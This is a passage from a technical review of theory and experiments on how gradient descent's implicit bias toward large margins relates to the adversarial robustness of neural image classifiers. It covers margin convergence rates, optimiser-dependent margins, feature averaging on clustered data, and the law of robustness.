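Theory gives a separate reason to expect robustness from long training. After a network has fitted its data, the cross-entropy loss keeps increasing the output margins, and a theorem describes where the weights go. Lyu and Li (2019) proved most of it in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) filled a remaining gap in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*.

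### The maximum-margin theorem

The theorem covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights θ by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L, for some fixed L. A ReLU network without bias terms is homogeneous, with L equal to its number of layers, so doubling all the weights of a three-layer network multiplies its outputs by eight. Skip connections break the property, as do biases beyond the first layer.

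Suppose there are two classes. Let Φ(θ; x) be the network's output, whose sign decides the class, and let yₙ be the label of training input xₙ, either 1 or −1. The output margin on that example is yₙΦ(θ; xₙ). Let q(θ) be the smallest output margin in the training set. Larger weights inflate q without moving the decision boundary, so Lyu and Li divide by the size of the weights:

γ(θ) = q(θ) / ‖θ‖^L.

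This is the parameter-space margin. The theorem assumes that training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and that the loss has an exponential tail, as cross-entropy does. It also assumes that the loss at some moment is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on a smoothed version of γ never decreases, the weights grow without limit, and their direction θ/‖θ‖ converges to that of a stationary point of this problem:

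minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yₙΦ(θ; xₙ) ≥ 1 for every n.

Solving it is the same as maximising γ. Rescaling any network that fits the data so that its smallest output margin is exactly 1 gives its weights a norm of γ^(−1/L), which shrinks as γ grows.

Training heads there because the loss has an exponential tail. Each example contributes to the weight update roughly in proportion to e raised to minus its margin, so an example with margin 30 contributes about 1/22,000 as much as one with margin 20. Late in training, only the examples with the smallest margins matter. At a stationary point, the weights are a weighted sum of only those examples' gradients.

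Lyu and Li showed that any direction the weights keep returning to must be stationary in this sense, but they left open whether the direction converges. Ji and Telgarsky proved that it does. Neither result guarantees the largest possible γ. In a linear model every stationary point achieves it, but Lyu and Li point out that for deep networks it is easy to construct examples in which gradient descent ends with a smaller γ. In some settings the limiting network is also easy to attack.

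### From the weights to the input

γ is not the input margin, but the two are linked. If the network with its weights rescaled to norm 1 has Lipschitz constant β, the distance from a training point to the boundary is at least γ/β. For fully connected ReLU networks β is at most 1, because the norms of the layers also bound the slope. There γ is itself a certified ℓ2 radius, and ordinary training does widen a certificate. It is a very loose one, since the norm of all the weights is usually far larger than it needs to be to bound the slope.

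Lyu and Li measured the margin as they trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST. They raised the learning rate as the loss fell and rescaled the loss so that it would not round to zero. Between epochs 38 and 10,000, the training loss fell from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸⁸², and the normalised margin rose 21-fold, from 5.65 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.18 × 10⁻³. Test accuracy fell from 99.3% to 99.1%.

Robustness improved much less. Lyu and Li measured it with the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack, which uses differences between logits, so it still works when the softmax collapses. On test images, the five checkpoints they compared were almost equally robust at radii below 0.2. At larger radii, robustness increased from the first checkpoint to the fourth. The fifth had a normalised margin 2.6 times that of the fourth, but at some radii it was little or no more robust. Lyu and Li suggest that the network's local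 slope was changing too. If the slope rose along with the margin, the ratio that determines the certified radius would have changed far less than the margin.

### Two neurons and two points

*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, by Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), works out the speed in about the smallest non-linear case there is. The network has one input and two ReLUs:

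Φ(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂).

The example has two training points, −1 with label −1 and 1 with label 1, and an exponential loss. Gradient flow converges to the best boundary, which is at 0 and gives a margin of 1. In this example, the margin is a distance in input space.

Once the loss is below one half, each neuron comes to specialise on one point. The first is active at 1 and silent at −1, and the second is the other way round. Where both are active the output is (w₁ − w₂)x + b₁ − b₂, so the boundary lies at

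x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

Write s₁ = w₁ + b₁ for the output margin at 1 and s₂ = b₂ − w₂ for the output margin at −1. With step size η, each step of gradient descent adds ½ηe^(−s₁) to both w₁ and b₁. It also adds ½ηe^(−s₂) to b₂ and subtracts the same amount from w₂. The quantities w₁ − b₁ and w₂ + b₂ therefore stay fixed from then on. Call their sum C. A little algebra gives

b₂ − b₁ = ½(s₂ − s₁) + ½C.

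The smaller of s₁ and s₂ always grows faster, so the difference between them shrinks to zero and the numerator approaches ½C. The denominator grows only like ln t, because each step shrinks exponentially as the margins rise. The gap between the network's margin and the best one therefore shrinks like 1/ln t. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved this rate for any fixed step size up to 0.5 and almost every starting point with a loss below one half. The exceptions are those where C is zero.

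Halving a gap that shrinks like 1/ln t requires squaring the number of steps t, because that doubles ln t. If it takes 10⁴ steps to reach a given gap, it takes 10⁸ to reach half that gap and 10¹⁶ to reach a quarter of it.

A common initialisation sets the biases to zero, so the boundary starts at 0, which is the best position. If the two weights differ in size, training first moves the boundary away from 0 and then slowly back. The update rules give the following path for starting weights of 2.85 and −0.25 and a step size of 0.05.

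| Steps | Boundary | Input margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 600 | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| 10,000 | 0.165 | 0.835 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.105 | 0.895 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.077 | 0.923 |

Smorodinsky and colleagues also ran 10,000 simulations from random weights with zero biases. Only 2,368 fitted both points, because the weights have to start with the right signs. In all of these the numerator settled, usually within a few hundred thousand steps, and the final values closely matched the distribution the theory predicts. In about 10% of them it settled at 1 or more. Such a network comes within 0.01 of the best margin only when the denominator reaches about 100, which takes roughly 10⁴³ steps.

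### What the slow rate costs

Smorodinsky and colleagues conclude that gradient descent cannot optimise the robustness margin efficiently, which is right for the last few per cent of the margin. But a certificate at a given radius needs only a margin larger than that radius, and a boundary at 0.1 still leaves a margin of 0.9. In the path above, the margin never falls below about 0.79.

The typical simulated run does better. By the formula, half of the successful runs have a numerator below 0.38, and after 10,000 steps the denominator is at least 6.2, so those runs have margins above 0.93. Even a run whose numerator settles at 1 needs at most about 440,000 steps to reach a margin of 0.9.

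They anticipated part of this objection and proved a bound for finite training times. For a first weight between 2.7 and 3 and a second between −0.5 and 0, with zero biases, the boundary stays at least

1 / (25 + 5 ln(1 + 4ηt))

from the best place, for every t from 7/η onwards. With a step size of 0.3, that comes to about 0.024 at the earliest step the bound covers and 0.011 after a million steps. So the bound guarantees a loss of one or two per cent of the margin, which would rarely change whether a certificate succeeds.

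### Whether larger networks inherit the problem

Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that if convergence is this slow in a minimal network, it is very unlikely to be faster in a complex one, which could contain the same two-neuron system. Lyu and Li's proof that the weights of a homogeneous network grow only like (ln t)^(1/L) supports this argument. If a deeper network also carries a leftover from initialisation that keeps a fixed size, as the numerator does here, the leftover's effect would fade even more slowly.

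It is still a plausibility argument, and their own paper gives a reason to doubt it. They explain that even if the weights grow slowly, biases and non-linearities might move a non-linear network's boundary quickly, which is why the two-neuron case needed a proof. In a wide network, the pair would not be isolated, because many other neurons respond to the same examples and can move the boundary. The small network is not always the easier case, either. About three quarters of the two-neuron runs never fit both points, while large image classifiers can fit even randomly labelled data.

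The MNIST experiment suggests that the slowness carries over, at least for γ. With a constant learning rate, Lyu and Li's networks had a normalised margin of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 epochs, compared with 1.2 × 10⁻³ when the learning rate rose as the loss fell. At epoch 38 of the accelerated run, the margin was less than 5% of its final value, a much larger gap than in the two-neuron case. Stopping at the usual time would forgo most of the available γ, though the attacks showed that robustness grew much less than γ did.

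### Faster methods

The margin grows slowly because of the optimiser, and faster optimisers exist for linear models. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) first proved that gradient descent on a linear classifier converges to the maximum-margin solution at a logarithmic rate. The gradient shrinks with the loss, so with a fixed learning rate the weights soon hardly move. The obvious remedy is to raise the learning rate as the loss falls.

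| Method, for linear classifiers | Gap to the best margin after t steps | To halve the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, fixed step size | 1/ln t | Square the steps |
| Gradient descent, aggressive step sizes | ln t/√t | Slightly more than 4 times the steps |
| Normalised gradient descent | 1/t | Twice the steps |
| The same with a special form of momentum | About 1/t² | About 1.4 times the steps |
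| Progressive rescaling | Exponentially small | A fixed number of extra steps |

Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved the second rate in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. Normalised gradient descent divides each gradient by the current loss. Ji, Srebro and Telgarsky (2021) introduced the momentum version in *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration*. With 10,000 examples scaled to length at most 1 and a best margin of 0.01, the momentum version is guaranteed to reach a quarter of that margin within about 1,200 steps.

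Wang, Min and Wu introduced progressive rescaling in *Achieving Margin Maximization Exponentially Fast via Progressive Norm Rescaling* (2023). They explain the slowness of the older methods in the same way as the two-neuron example. The weights keep a component of roughly fixed size perpendicular to the best direction, and the error in their direction is that component divided by their total length. The length grows like ln t under gradient descent and like t under the normalised version. Progressive rescaling repeatedly stretches the whole weight vector, which leaves the classifier unchanged but moves the weights to a region where the gradient reliably pulls them back towards the best direction.

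All of these methods count as ordinary training, but the proofs do not extend to deep networks. Wang and colleagues saw better test performance when they tried their method on homogeneous versions of deep networks. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that very large steps in a non-linear network can overshoot or permanently switch off ReLUs. They also warn that the faster methods may not lead to the same solution.

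### Which margin each optimiser widens

The theorem measures weights by their ℓ2 norm because gradient descent takes the steepest step in that norm. Sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, takes the steepest step in ℓ∞, and coordinate descent, which moves only the weight with the largest gradient, does so in ℓ1. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich et al., 2024) extends the theorem to this family of optimisers, showing that each moves towards a stationary point of the margin problem in its own norm.

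Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* that these weight norms translate exactly into input distances in a linear classifier. A perturbation δ changes the score w·x by at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, by at most ‖w‖₁‖δ‖∞, and by at most ‖w‖∞‖δ‖₁. An input's distance to the boundary, measured in one of the norms of δ, is its output margin divided by the paired norm of w, so keeping ‖w‖∞ small protects against ℓ1 perturbations.

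Suppose the training points are (2, 1) and (−2, −1), with opposite labels, and the boundary passes through the origin. Each method converges to a different classifier.

| Method | Direction of w | ℓ1 distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.12 | 1.5 |
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 2.24 | 1.67 |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Sign descent has the smallest distance of the three under ℓ∞ attack, the threat that most empirical work on images considers. This matters because Adam often behaves like sign descent. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) constructs a learning problem in which stochastic gradient descent finds a solution more robust to both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks than the one an adaptive method finds. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient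 descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023) reports that, in practice, the two kinds of optimiser differ little in ordinary test performance but more in robustness.

In deep networks, Adam's bias depends on the learning-rate schedule. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that with smooth activations Adam favours the ℓ∞ margin on the weights if the learning rate decays faster than t^(1/L − 1) and the weights settle in one direction. Extending the proof to ReLU networks requires a further assumption. That assumption seemed to fail in their MNIST experiments, but Adam still reached a large ℓ∞ margin.

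Engineers usually keep the learning rate constant or lower it more slowly. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, analyses these cases. For a three-layer network, the behaviour changes at exponents of about −0.67 and −0.17.

| Learning rate, three layers | Margin on the weights that Adam favours |
|---|---|
| Decays faster than t^(−0.67) | ℓ∞ |
| Between t^(−0.67) and t^(−0.17) | ℓ∞, if the gradient settles in a direction with no zero entries |
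| Decays more slowly than t^(−0.17), or constant | A weighted ℓ2 margin that differs from run to run |

The change comes from the running average of squared gradients in Adam's denominator, which can decay only at a fixed rate. With a constant learning rate, the gradients late in training shrink so fast that the average mostly reflects earlier, larger ones. Adam then becomes gradient descent with a permanent scale factor for each weight, set early in training. For deep linear networks, Gronich and Vardi proved that no fixed norm describes the outcome across all runs.

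Under Adam, the margin's growth rate also depends on how quickly the running average of squared gradients decays. At the usual decay rate of β₂ = 0.999, the loss eventually falls by a factor of e about every 2,000 steps, so the output margin grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, t. The 1/ln t bound for the two-neuron network applies to plain gradient descent and does not carry over to Adam.

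These results leave out Adam's small stability constant. If training runs long enough for that constant to dominate the denominator, Adam should favour the ordinary ℓ2 margin. When Gronich and Vardi trained three-layer ReLU networks on 1,024 MNIST images with the default constant of 10⁻⁸, the margins for most of training looked much the same as without it. The ℓ2 margin rose only late in the runs, while the ℓ∞ margin fell under the faster-decaying schedules.

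A large ℓ∞ margin on the weights gives only a loose certificate against ℓ∞ attacks. The bound on how far an ℓ∞ perturbation can move a unit depends on the sum of the absolute values of that unit's weights. Capping the largest weight limits this sum only to the cap times the number of inputs, which is 784 times the cap in the first layer of an MNIST network, and the slack multiplies through the later layers. Planning for a certificate is even harder with a constant learning rate, because the favoured margin is known only after the run.

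Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, is better matched to ℓ2 certificates. Gronich and Vardi proved, under the same kind of conditions, that it is biased towards a large margin relative to the largest spectral norm of any layer. A layer's spectral norm is the most it can stretch an input. In a bias-free ReLU network with two classes and K layers, the output margin divided by the K-th power of the largest such norm is a valid certified ℓ2 radius. If the theorem held for ReLU networks, Muon would therefore tend to raise this Lipschitz certificate directly. The certificate would still be as loose as any product of layer bounds, and Gronich and Vardi leave the consequences for adversarial robustness open.

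## Clustered data and margins smaller than the data allow

Training can widen a network's parameter-space margin and still leave it much easier to attack than another network that fits the same data. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved this for two-layer ReLU networks in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*. They constructed a robust network for a certain kind of training set, then showed that gradient flow on the same data always converges to a non-robust one.

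### The robust network that gradient flow misses

The training points have d coordinates and length √d, and any two are nearly at right angles, as random directions usually are when d is large. The hand-built network has one neuron per training point. A negative bias keeps each neuron inactive unless the input is close to its point, so only one neuron is active near any training point and the output changes slowly there. If the points are almost exactly orthogonal, changing an answer takes a perturbation of about √d/4 or more. No network could withstand perturbations much larger than 0.71√d on such data, because that is half the distance between two orthogonal points.

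By the maximum-margin theorem, gradient flow converges in direction to a stationary point of the margin problem. Vardi and colleagues proved that, at every such stationary point, subtracting a single vector from any positive training point, or adding it to any negative one, flips the network's predicted label. This vector is the sum of the training points, each multiplied by its label of 1 or −1, scaled to a length of order √(d/m), where m is the number of points. If the points are close enough to orthogonal for m to grow in proportion to d, the vector's length stays bounded while the points have length √d.

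The result holds for any width and any starting weights from which training fits the data. But it covers only the training points, and it requires fewer of them than dimensions. In experiments, the same vector also flipped almost all the labels in training sets with many more points than dimensions.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removed both limits by replacing the single points with clusters. Each of the k clusters is a Gaussian cloud around a centre of length √d, with a standard deviation of at most 1 in every coordinate, and all its points have the same label. The centres must be nearly orthogonal, and few enough that a point's overlaps with all the other centres add up to at most about a tenth of its overlap with its own centre. Each class must hold a fixed share of the clusters. The training set needs about k(ln d)² examples, enough to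 include some from every cluster.

Under these assumptions, gradient flow produces a network that classifies almost every new point correctly, even if the network has far more weights than there are training examples. A network with one neuron per cluster is also accurate and withstands every perturbation of length up to √d/8, but the trained network fails under perturbations of length of order √(d/k).

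The perturbation that fools the trained network is the signed sum of the cluster centres, so it does not depend on the network or, apart from its sign, on the input. An attacker who knew the centres could therefore fool any network that gradient flow might produce without seeing the network. Researchers had already observed in real classifiers that some perturbations work on many inputs and some work on many networks. If the clusters are tight, fooling a rule that copies the label of the nearest training point takes a perturbation of order √d, so even this simple rule is harder to fool than the trained network.

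### Why averaging costs a factor of √K

In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) argued that the fragility arises because ReLU neurons learn only the average direction of each class. They made the cluster centres exactly orthogonal, rescaled the data so that each centre has length 1, and called the K clusters subclasses of the two classes.

Write xₖ for the component of an input x along the k-th centre, with Σ₊ for a sum over the positive subclasses and Σ₋ for a sum over the negative ones. The averaging network computes

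F(x) = max(0, Σ₊ xₖ) − max(0, Σ₋ xₖ).

At the centre of a positive subclass, one component is 1 and the rest are 0, so F = 1. Now let an attacker lower every positive component by 1/K and raise every negative one by 1/K. With K₁ positive subclasses, the first sum falls to 1 − K₁/K and the second rises to (K − K₁)/K. These are equal, so the input has reached the decision boundary. The perturbation has K components of size 1/K, and its length is

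√(K × 1/K²) = 1/√K.

All K small changes add up in the output, while the perturbation's length grows only with the square root of their number.

The robust alternative gives each subclass its own neuron and raises each neuron's output to a power p of at least 2:

G(x) = Σ₊ max(0, xₖ)ᵖ − Σ₋ max(0, xₖ)ᵖ.

Suppose the attacker lowers the component that equals 1 by a, and raises the negative components by amounts that form a vector of length b. The negative sum is at most bᵖ, because for p ≥ 2 the attacker gains nothing by spreading a fixed length over several components. Reaching the boundary therefore requires b ≥ 1 − a, so the squared length of the perturbation is at least a² + (1 − a)². This bound is smallest at a = ½, where it gives a length of √2/2, or about 0.71, for any K.

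With one subclass per class (K = 2), the two networks are equally robust. Averaging reduces the radius from 0.71 to 0.5 when K = 4, and to 0.1 when K = 100. Min and Vidal proved that both radii also hold for nearly all inputs from noisy clusters, if the dimension is large enough relative to the noise and K².

Separate neurons are not enough without the power. With p = 1, spreading the attack becomes effective again, and the radius is 1/√(1 + K₂), where K₂ is the number of rival subclasses. For 100 subclasses split evenly, that is only 0.14. The robust network of Frei and colleagues uses ordinary ReLUs, but its negative biases give the same protection by stopping small increases from reaching the output.

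### An activation that separates the subclasses

Min and Vidal proposed changing the activation so that gradient flow would find the second network. In their polynomial ReLU, or pReLU, a unit with weights w outputs

max(0, w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹.

With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, it equals the ReLU's output times cosᵖ⁻¹ of the angle between w and x. With p = 3, a unit at 60 degrees to the input outputs a quarter of what a ReLU would.

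The power p matters most at the start of training. If the weights start very small, neurons first turn and only later grow. Each example of a neuron's own class that activates it pulls it towards that example, with a strength proportional to cosᵖ⁻¹ of the angle between them. Suppose a neuron's direction has components 0.6 and 0.3 along two centres of its class. With p = 1, both centres pull equally, so the neuron moves towards the direction halfway between them. With p = 3, the pulls are in the ratio 0.36 to 0.09, or 4 to 1, which is more uneven than the 2 to 1 ratio of the components, so the neuron turns towards the nearer centre. With p = 2, the pulls are also 2 to 1, so the ratio of the components stays the same.

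The parameter-space margin switches at the same value of p. To give every subclass centre an output margin of 1, an averaging network needs weights with half their squared norm equal to K₁^(p/2) + K₂^(p/2), while a network with a neuron for each subclass needs K. The smaller figure means the larger parameter-space margin. For 100 subclasses split evenly:

| Power p | Neurons along class averages | One neuron per subclass |
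|---|---|---|
| 1 (ReLU) | 14 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 707 | 100 |

With ReLUs, the averaging network has about seven times the robust network's parameter-space margin, but its input margin is about a seventh of the best classifier's. With p = 3, the robust network has the larger parameter-space margin.

### From conjecture to proof

In 2024, Min and Vidal proved the radii only for the two formulas, F and G. They conjectured that gradient flow with small initial weights would end close to F with ReLUs and close to G with p of 3 or somewhat more. They supported this with simulations and a partial analysis of how neurons change direction. Later work has proved both parts of the conjecture under extra conditions.

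Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved the ReLU half for ordinary gradient descent with the logistic loss, training only the first layer and keeping the second fixed. After a number of steps inversely proportional to the learning rate, every neuron is close to a multiple of the sum of its class's centres. The network then has nearly perfect accuracy on clean inputs and nearly zero accuracy under attacks of radius of order √(d/k). The slow convergence of the margin therefore offers no protection, because the network is fragile long before it approaches the limit in the maximum-margin theorem. Frei and colleagues had already proved, without relying on the conjecture, that ReLU networks are fragile at every possible limit of gradient flow. Li and colleagues added the form of the fragile network and how soon it appears.

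Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved the other half for every p above 2. (A GMM, or Gaussian mixture model, describes data made of Gaussian clusters.) As the clusters become tighter, the trained network's radius approaches √2/2, or about 0.71. They also proved that no classifier can do better, because at that radius any classifier fails on at least the smaller class's share of the inputs, which is half if the classes are balanced.

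The 2025 proof uses squared error instead of a classification loss and covers only a certain window of training. It also requires every neuron that responds to its class's centres to start clearly closer to one of them than to the others. Random weights in high dimensions do not meet this condition, because their cosines with the centres are all close to zero. When Min and Vidal trained a network from small random weights, it still reached the robust solution, but more slowly.

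Their simulations also show that robustness depends on the network's architecture, normalisation and initial weights. On 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a two-layer pReLU network with p = 3 came close to the best possible robustness. A two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer one, a network with tanh units and a linear classifier all fell well short. So did a network that used the power p = 3 without dividing by ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹, although it can represent the same functions. The pReLU network also failed when its initial weights were large. Training accuracy would not have revealed the last two failures, because both networks still fitted the training data perfectly.

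### Finer labels

Averaging discards the differences between subclasses, and binary labels don't require the network to keep them. Li and colleagues therefore trained a network of ordinary ReLUs to predict the cluster, then compared the total probability of the positive clusters with that of the negative ones to get the binary label. They proved that gradient descent then aligns each neuron with a single cluster centre, and that the resulting classifier withstands perturbations of order √d, the best possible up to a constant. Because the highest score dominates the softmax, small increases spread over many clusters no longer accumulate.

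Finer labels alone do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues constructed another network that identifies the clusters almost perfectly, with a loss close to zero, yet fails at a perturbation radius of order √(d/k). Each of its neurons points along its own cluster's centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. Gradient descent from small initial weights does not converge to this network, so with finer labels its implicit bias favours robustness.

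To test the idea on images, Li and colleagues trained ResNet18 from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10, once with the usual ten labels and once with two (odd and even digits on MNIST, the first five and last five classes on CIFAR-10). The networks trained with ten labels kept more accuracy on the two-way task under ℓ2 PGD attacks. They report only PGD results here, which can overstate robustness. They also combined the ten scores by adding and subtracting them, which loses much of the theoretical gain. In the idealised model with ten subclasses, that rule has a radius of 0.41, compared with 0.32 for averaging and 0.71 for the best classifier.

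Training with ten labels does not make a CIFAR-10 network robust in absolute terms. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of a ResNet-56 that distinguished all ten classes, and it still fell to zero within 0.07 of the image they chose. Each class may contain unlabelled subclasses, but these experiments do not test whether averaging over them causes the remaining fragility.

### From idealised clusters to images

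The proofs require far more dimensions per cluster than images have. Suppose inputs have 3,072 coordinates, as CIFAR-10 images do, and the clusters have a radius of about 1 and exactly orthogonal centres of length 55. The condition of Frei and colleagues then allows at most nine clusters. With nine, averaging would roughly halve the robust radius, from 0.71 to 0.33. Li and colleagues need the dimension to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. Ignoring constants, that is ten billion dimensions for ten clusters.

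These requirements seem to come from the methods of proof, since averaging also occurs in settings that are far from meeting them. The 2024 simulations used ten subclasses in 1,000 dimensions, at a noise level where the condition of Frei and colleagues would not hold for even two. The neurons that contributed most to the output pointed along the class averages with ReLUs, but along the individual centres with p = 3. Li and colleagues saw the same averaging with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

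All the theorems concern two-layer networks, which is a more serious gap. The four-layer network in the 2025 simulations is only one example. The theory also does not cover convolution, attention, normalisation or skip connections, any of which might change what the neurons learn.

pReLU also helped on real images. Min and Vidal trained two-layer networks to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, using Adam and ordinary, fairly large initial weights. Robustness to a strong ℓ∞ version of PGD rose with p, and accuracy on clean images was slightly higher than with ReLUs. The reason may be different here, because the neurons did not learn individual digits. The hidden layer's responses varied in more independent directions as p increased, and Min and Vidal conjecture that this made the networks more robust.

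They also used a ResNet152 trained on ImageNet to extract features from Caltech256, another set of photographs, and grouped its 256 categories into ten arbitrary superclasses. These features form visible clusters, so this experiment matches the theory more closely than the first. Accuracy and robustness again rose with p, but neither experiment produced certificates.

A certificate based on clusters would need an encoder that produces them without magnifying small changes to the image. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a classifier based on clusters in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, and report certified accuracy of 78.2% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 45.7% on ImageNet at 1.0. But they started from an encoder that other researchers had already trained on adversarial examples, and fine-tuned it to make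 its features more Gaussian. The radii also depend on an estimate of the encoder's local Lipschitz constant, so these figures are weaker than proofs. They are evidence that clustered features help robustness, but not that ordinary training produces features good enough to certify.

### Whether the remedies count as ordinary training

Min and Vidal describe their 2025 result as robustness from standard learning methods, without an added defence. The training procedure fits that description, but they chose the activation, pReLU, to resist attacks, and did so knowing how the data were arranged. That purpose makes pReLU a targeted defence, though it requires unusually little computation, with nothing extra at run time beyond the activation itself.

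Using finer labels counts as ordinary training when the labels are already part of the task, as ImageNet's thousand classes are. If a developer pays annotators to divide classes further to make the network harder to attack, the labels are a defence. That defence may be expensive, and the developer has to know which divisions matter.

These results could most clearly lead to robustness through ordinary training if engineers adopted such changes to improve accuracy. That is conceivable for pReLU, which slightly improved clean accuracy on MNIST and Caltech256, but both gains came from two-layer classifiers, one of them trained on the features of a frozen network.

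## Model size and measured Lipschitz constants

Engineers already make networks larger because larger networks are usually more accurate. If size also made networks less steep, it would make them more robust without a targeted defence. There is a theoretical reason to hope for this, because a network with too few parameters has to be steep to fit noisy data closely. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves a lower bound on how steep it must be.

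### The law of robustness

Suppose a network has p parameters and outputs a single number between −1 and 1. Its training set contains n examples with d input coordinates each. The labels are noisy, so even the best possible predictor would have an average squared error of σ². Now suppose the network's training error is only σ² − ε, which means it has fitted some of the noise. The law of robustness states that, with high probability, its Lipschitz constant L satisfies

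L ≥ (ε/σ) √(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. This holds for every network of that size at once, however anyone trained it, as long as its weights are not astronomically large.

MNIST has n = 60,000 training images of d = 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. If we leave out the factor ε/σ, a network with 60,000 parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 28. With a million parameters the minimum is about 7, and with 47 million it is about 1. Fitting n points normally takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many.

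### Isoperimetry and the proof

The law assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. This means that for any function f with Lipschitz constant L, and any t ≥ 0,

P(|f(x) − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt² / (2cL²)),

where E f is the average of f over the data and c is a constant. In words, a function that changes slowly takes almost the same value at nearly every input, and the effect strengthens with the dimension. With d = 784 and c = 1, a function with L = 7 strays from its average by 1 or more with a probability of at most 0.0007. For L = 28, the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy isoperimetry with a moderate c if a typical input has a length of about 1. The law also covers mixtures of such distributions.

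To see where √(nd/p) comes from, suppose the labels are coin flips between 1 and −1, and take one function f with Lipschitz constant L. At least one of the two labels differs from the average of f by at least 1. By isoperimetry, f equals that label at a random input with probability at most about exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants. About half of the n examples have that label and f must fit them all, so f fits the data with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²).

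Rounding each of the network's p weights to a fine grid leaves a finite number N of functions, with ln N roughly proportional to p. The probability that at least one of them fits is at most N exp(−nd/L²), which is tiny unless ln N is at least about nd/L². A fit therefore requires p to be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p), which is the law.

### Why size is not sufficient

About nd parameters are also enough for a smooth fit to exist. Bubeck and Sellke construct one by placing a smooth bump at each training point. The bump's height equals the point's label, and it falls to zero at a distance of 1. Random points in high dimensions are farther apart than that, so each bump is zero at every other training point. The construction's parameters are the n positions and labels, a total of n(d + 1) numbers.

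But this function would be useless as a classifier, because a new random input also lies more than 1 away from every training point, and the function outputs zero there. The law concerns which functions a network can represent, not which of them training finds. On the clustered data of Frei and colleagues, for example, gradient flow produces a fragile network at any width.

The law does not apply to a network that never fits the noise, even if it is small. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early could prevent a network from fitting the noise. They add that compressing a large network into a small one does not help, because the small network's minimum Lipschitz constant falls only by a logarithmic factor.

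On real images, the minimum slope is lower than 7. If 1% of the labels are wrong at random, σ is about 0.2. For a perfect fit, ε/σ equals σ, so 7 becomes 1.4. The law also assumes inputs of length about 1, while an MNIST digit with pixel values from 0 to 1 has a length of about 9, so the minimum slope in pixel units is roughly 0.15. If a network's slope never exceeded that value, its output could not change sign within a distance of 6 from an image where it was 1 or −1. Unless the constants are very unfavourable, a million parameters are well above the minimum the law sets for useful certificates on MNIST, so a shortage of parameters would not explain why ordinary training fails to produce them.

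Bubeck and Sellke's own comparison with experiments, which they call highly speculative, uses MNIST networks of several sizes that Madry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. If the digits vary in only 15 to 150 effective dimensions, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters, which is closer to the experimental results than the classical rule of one parameter per example. The same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet. But adversarial training is a targeted defence, so the experiments suggest that a defence needs a large enough network to work, and do not show how size affects robustness without one.

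### Other data and classifiers

Isoperimetry is hard to check for photographs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) therefore proves two bounds for any data whose input vectors have length at most 1. The first replaces √(nd/p) with √(n/p), so it no longer rules out a smooth fit once there are about as many parameters as examples. The paper stresses that having enough parameters is necessary for a smooth fit but not sufficient.

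Their second bound, of order n^(1/d), applies to networks of any size. As n noisy examples fill a bounded d-dimensional space, points with different labels end up close together, and any function that fits them has to be steep. MNIST's 60,000 training images are far too few to crowd a 784-dimensional space, and 60,000^(1/784) is only about 1.01. If the digits had only ten effective dimensions, the bound would be of order 3.

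Rescaling a classifier's scores changes L but not its decisions, so *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) restates the law in terms of the average input margin. For a finite set of classifiers, p is the logarithm of their number. If even the best of them makes some errors, any classifier in the set that fits the training data clearly better than that has an average input margin of at most about √(p/(nd)). For networks with continuous weights, the paper proves the same kind of limit for the average output margin divided by L, the ratio used in the Lipschitz certificate.

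The table applies the three results to MNIST, with constants and noise factors left out and inputs scaled to a length of about 1.

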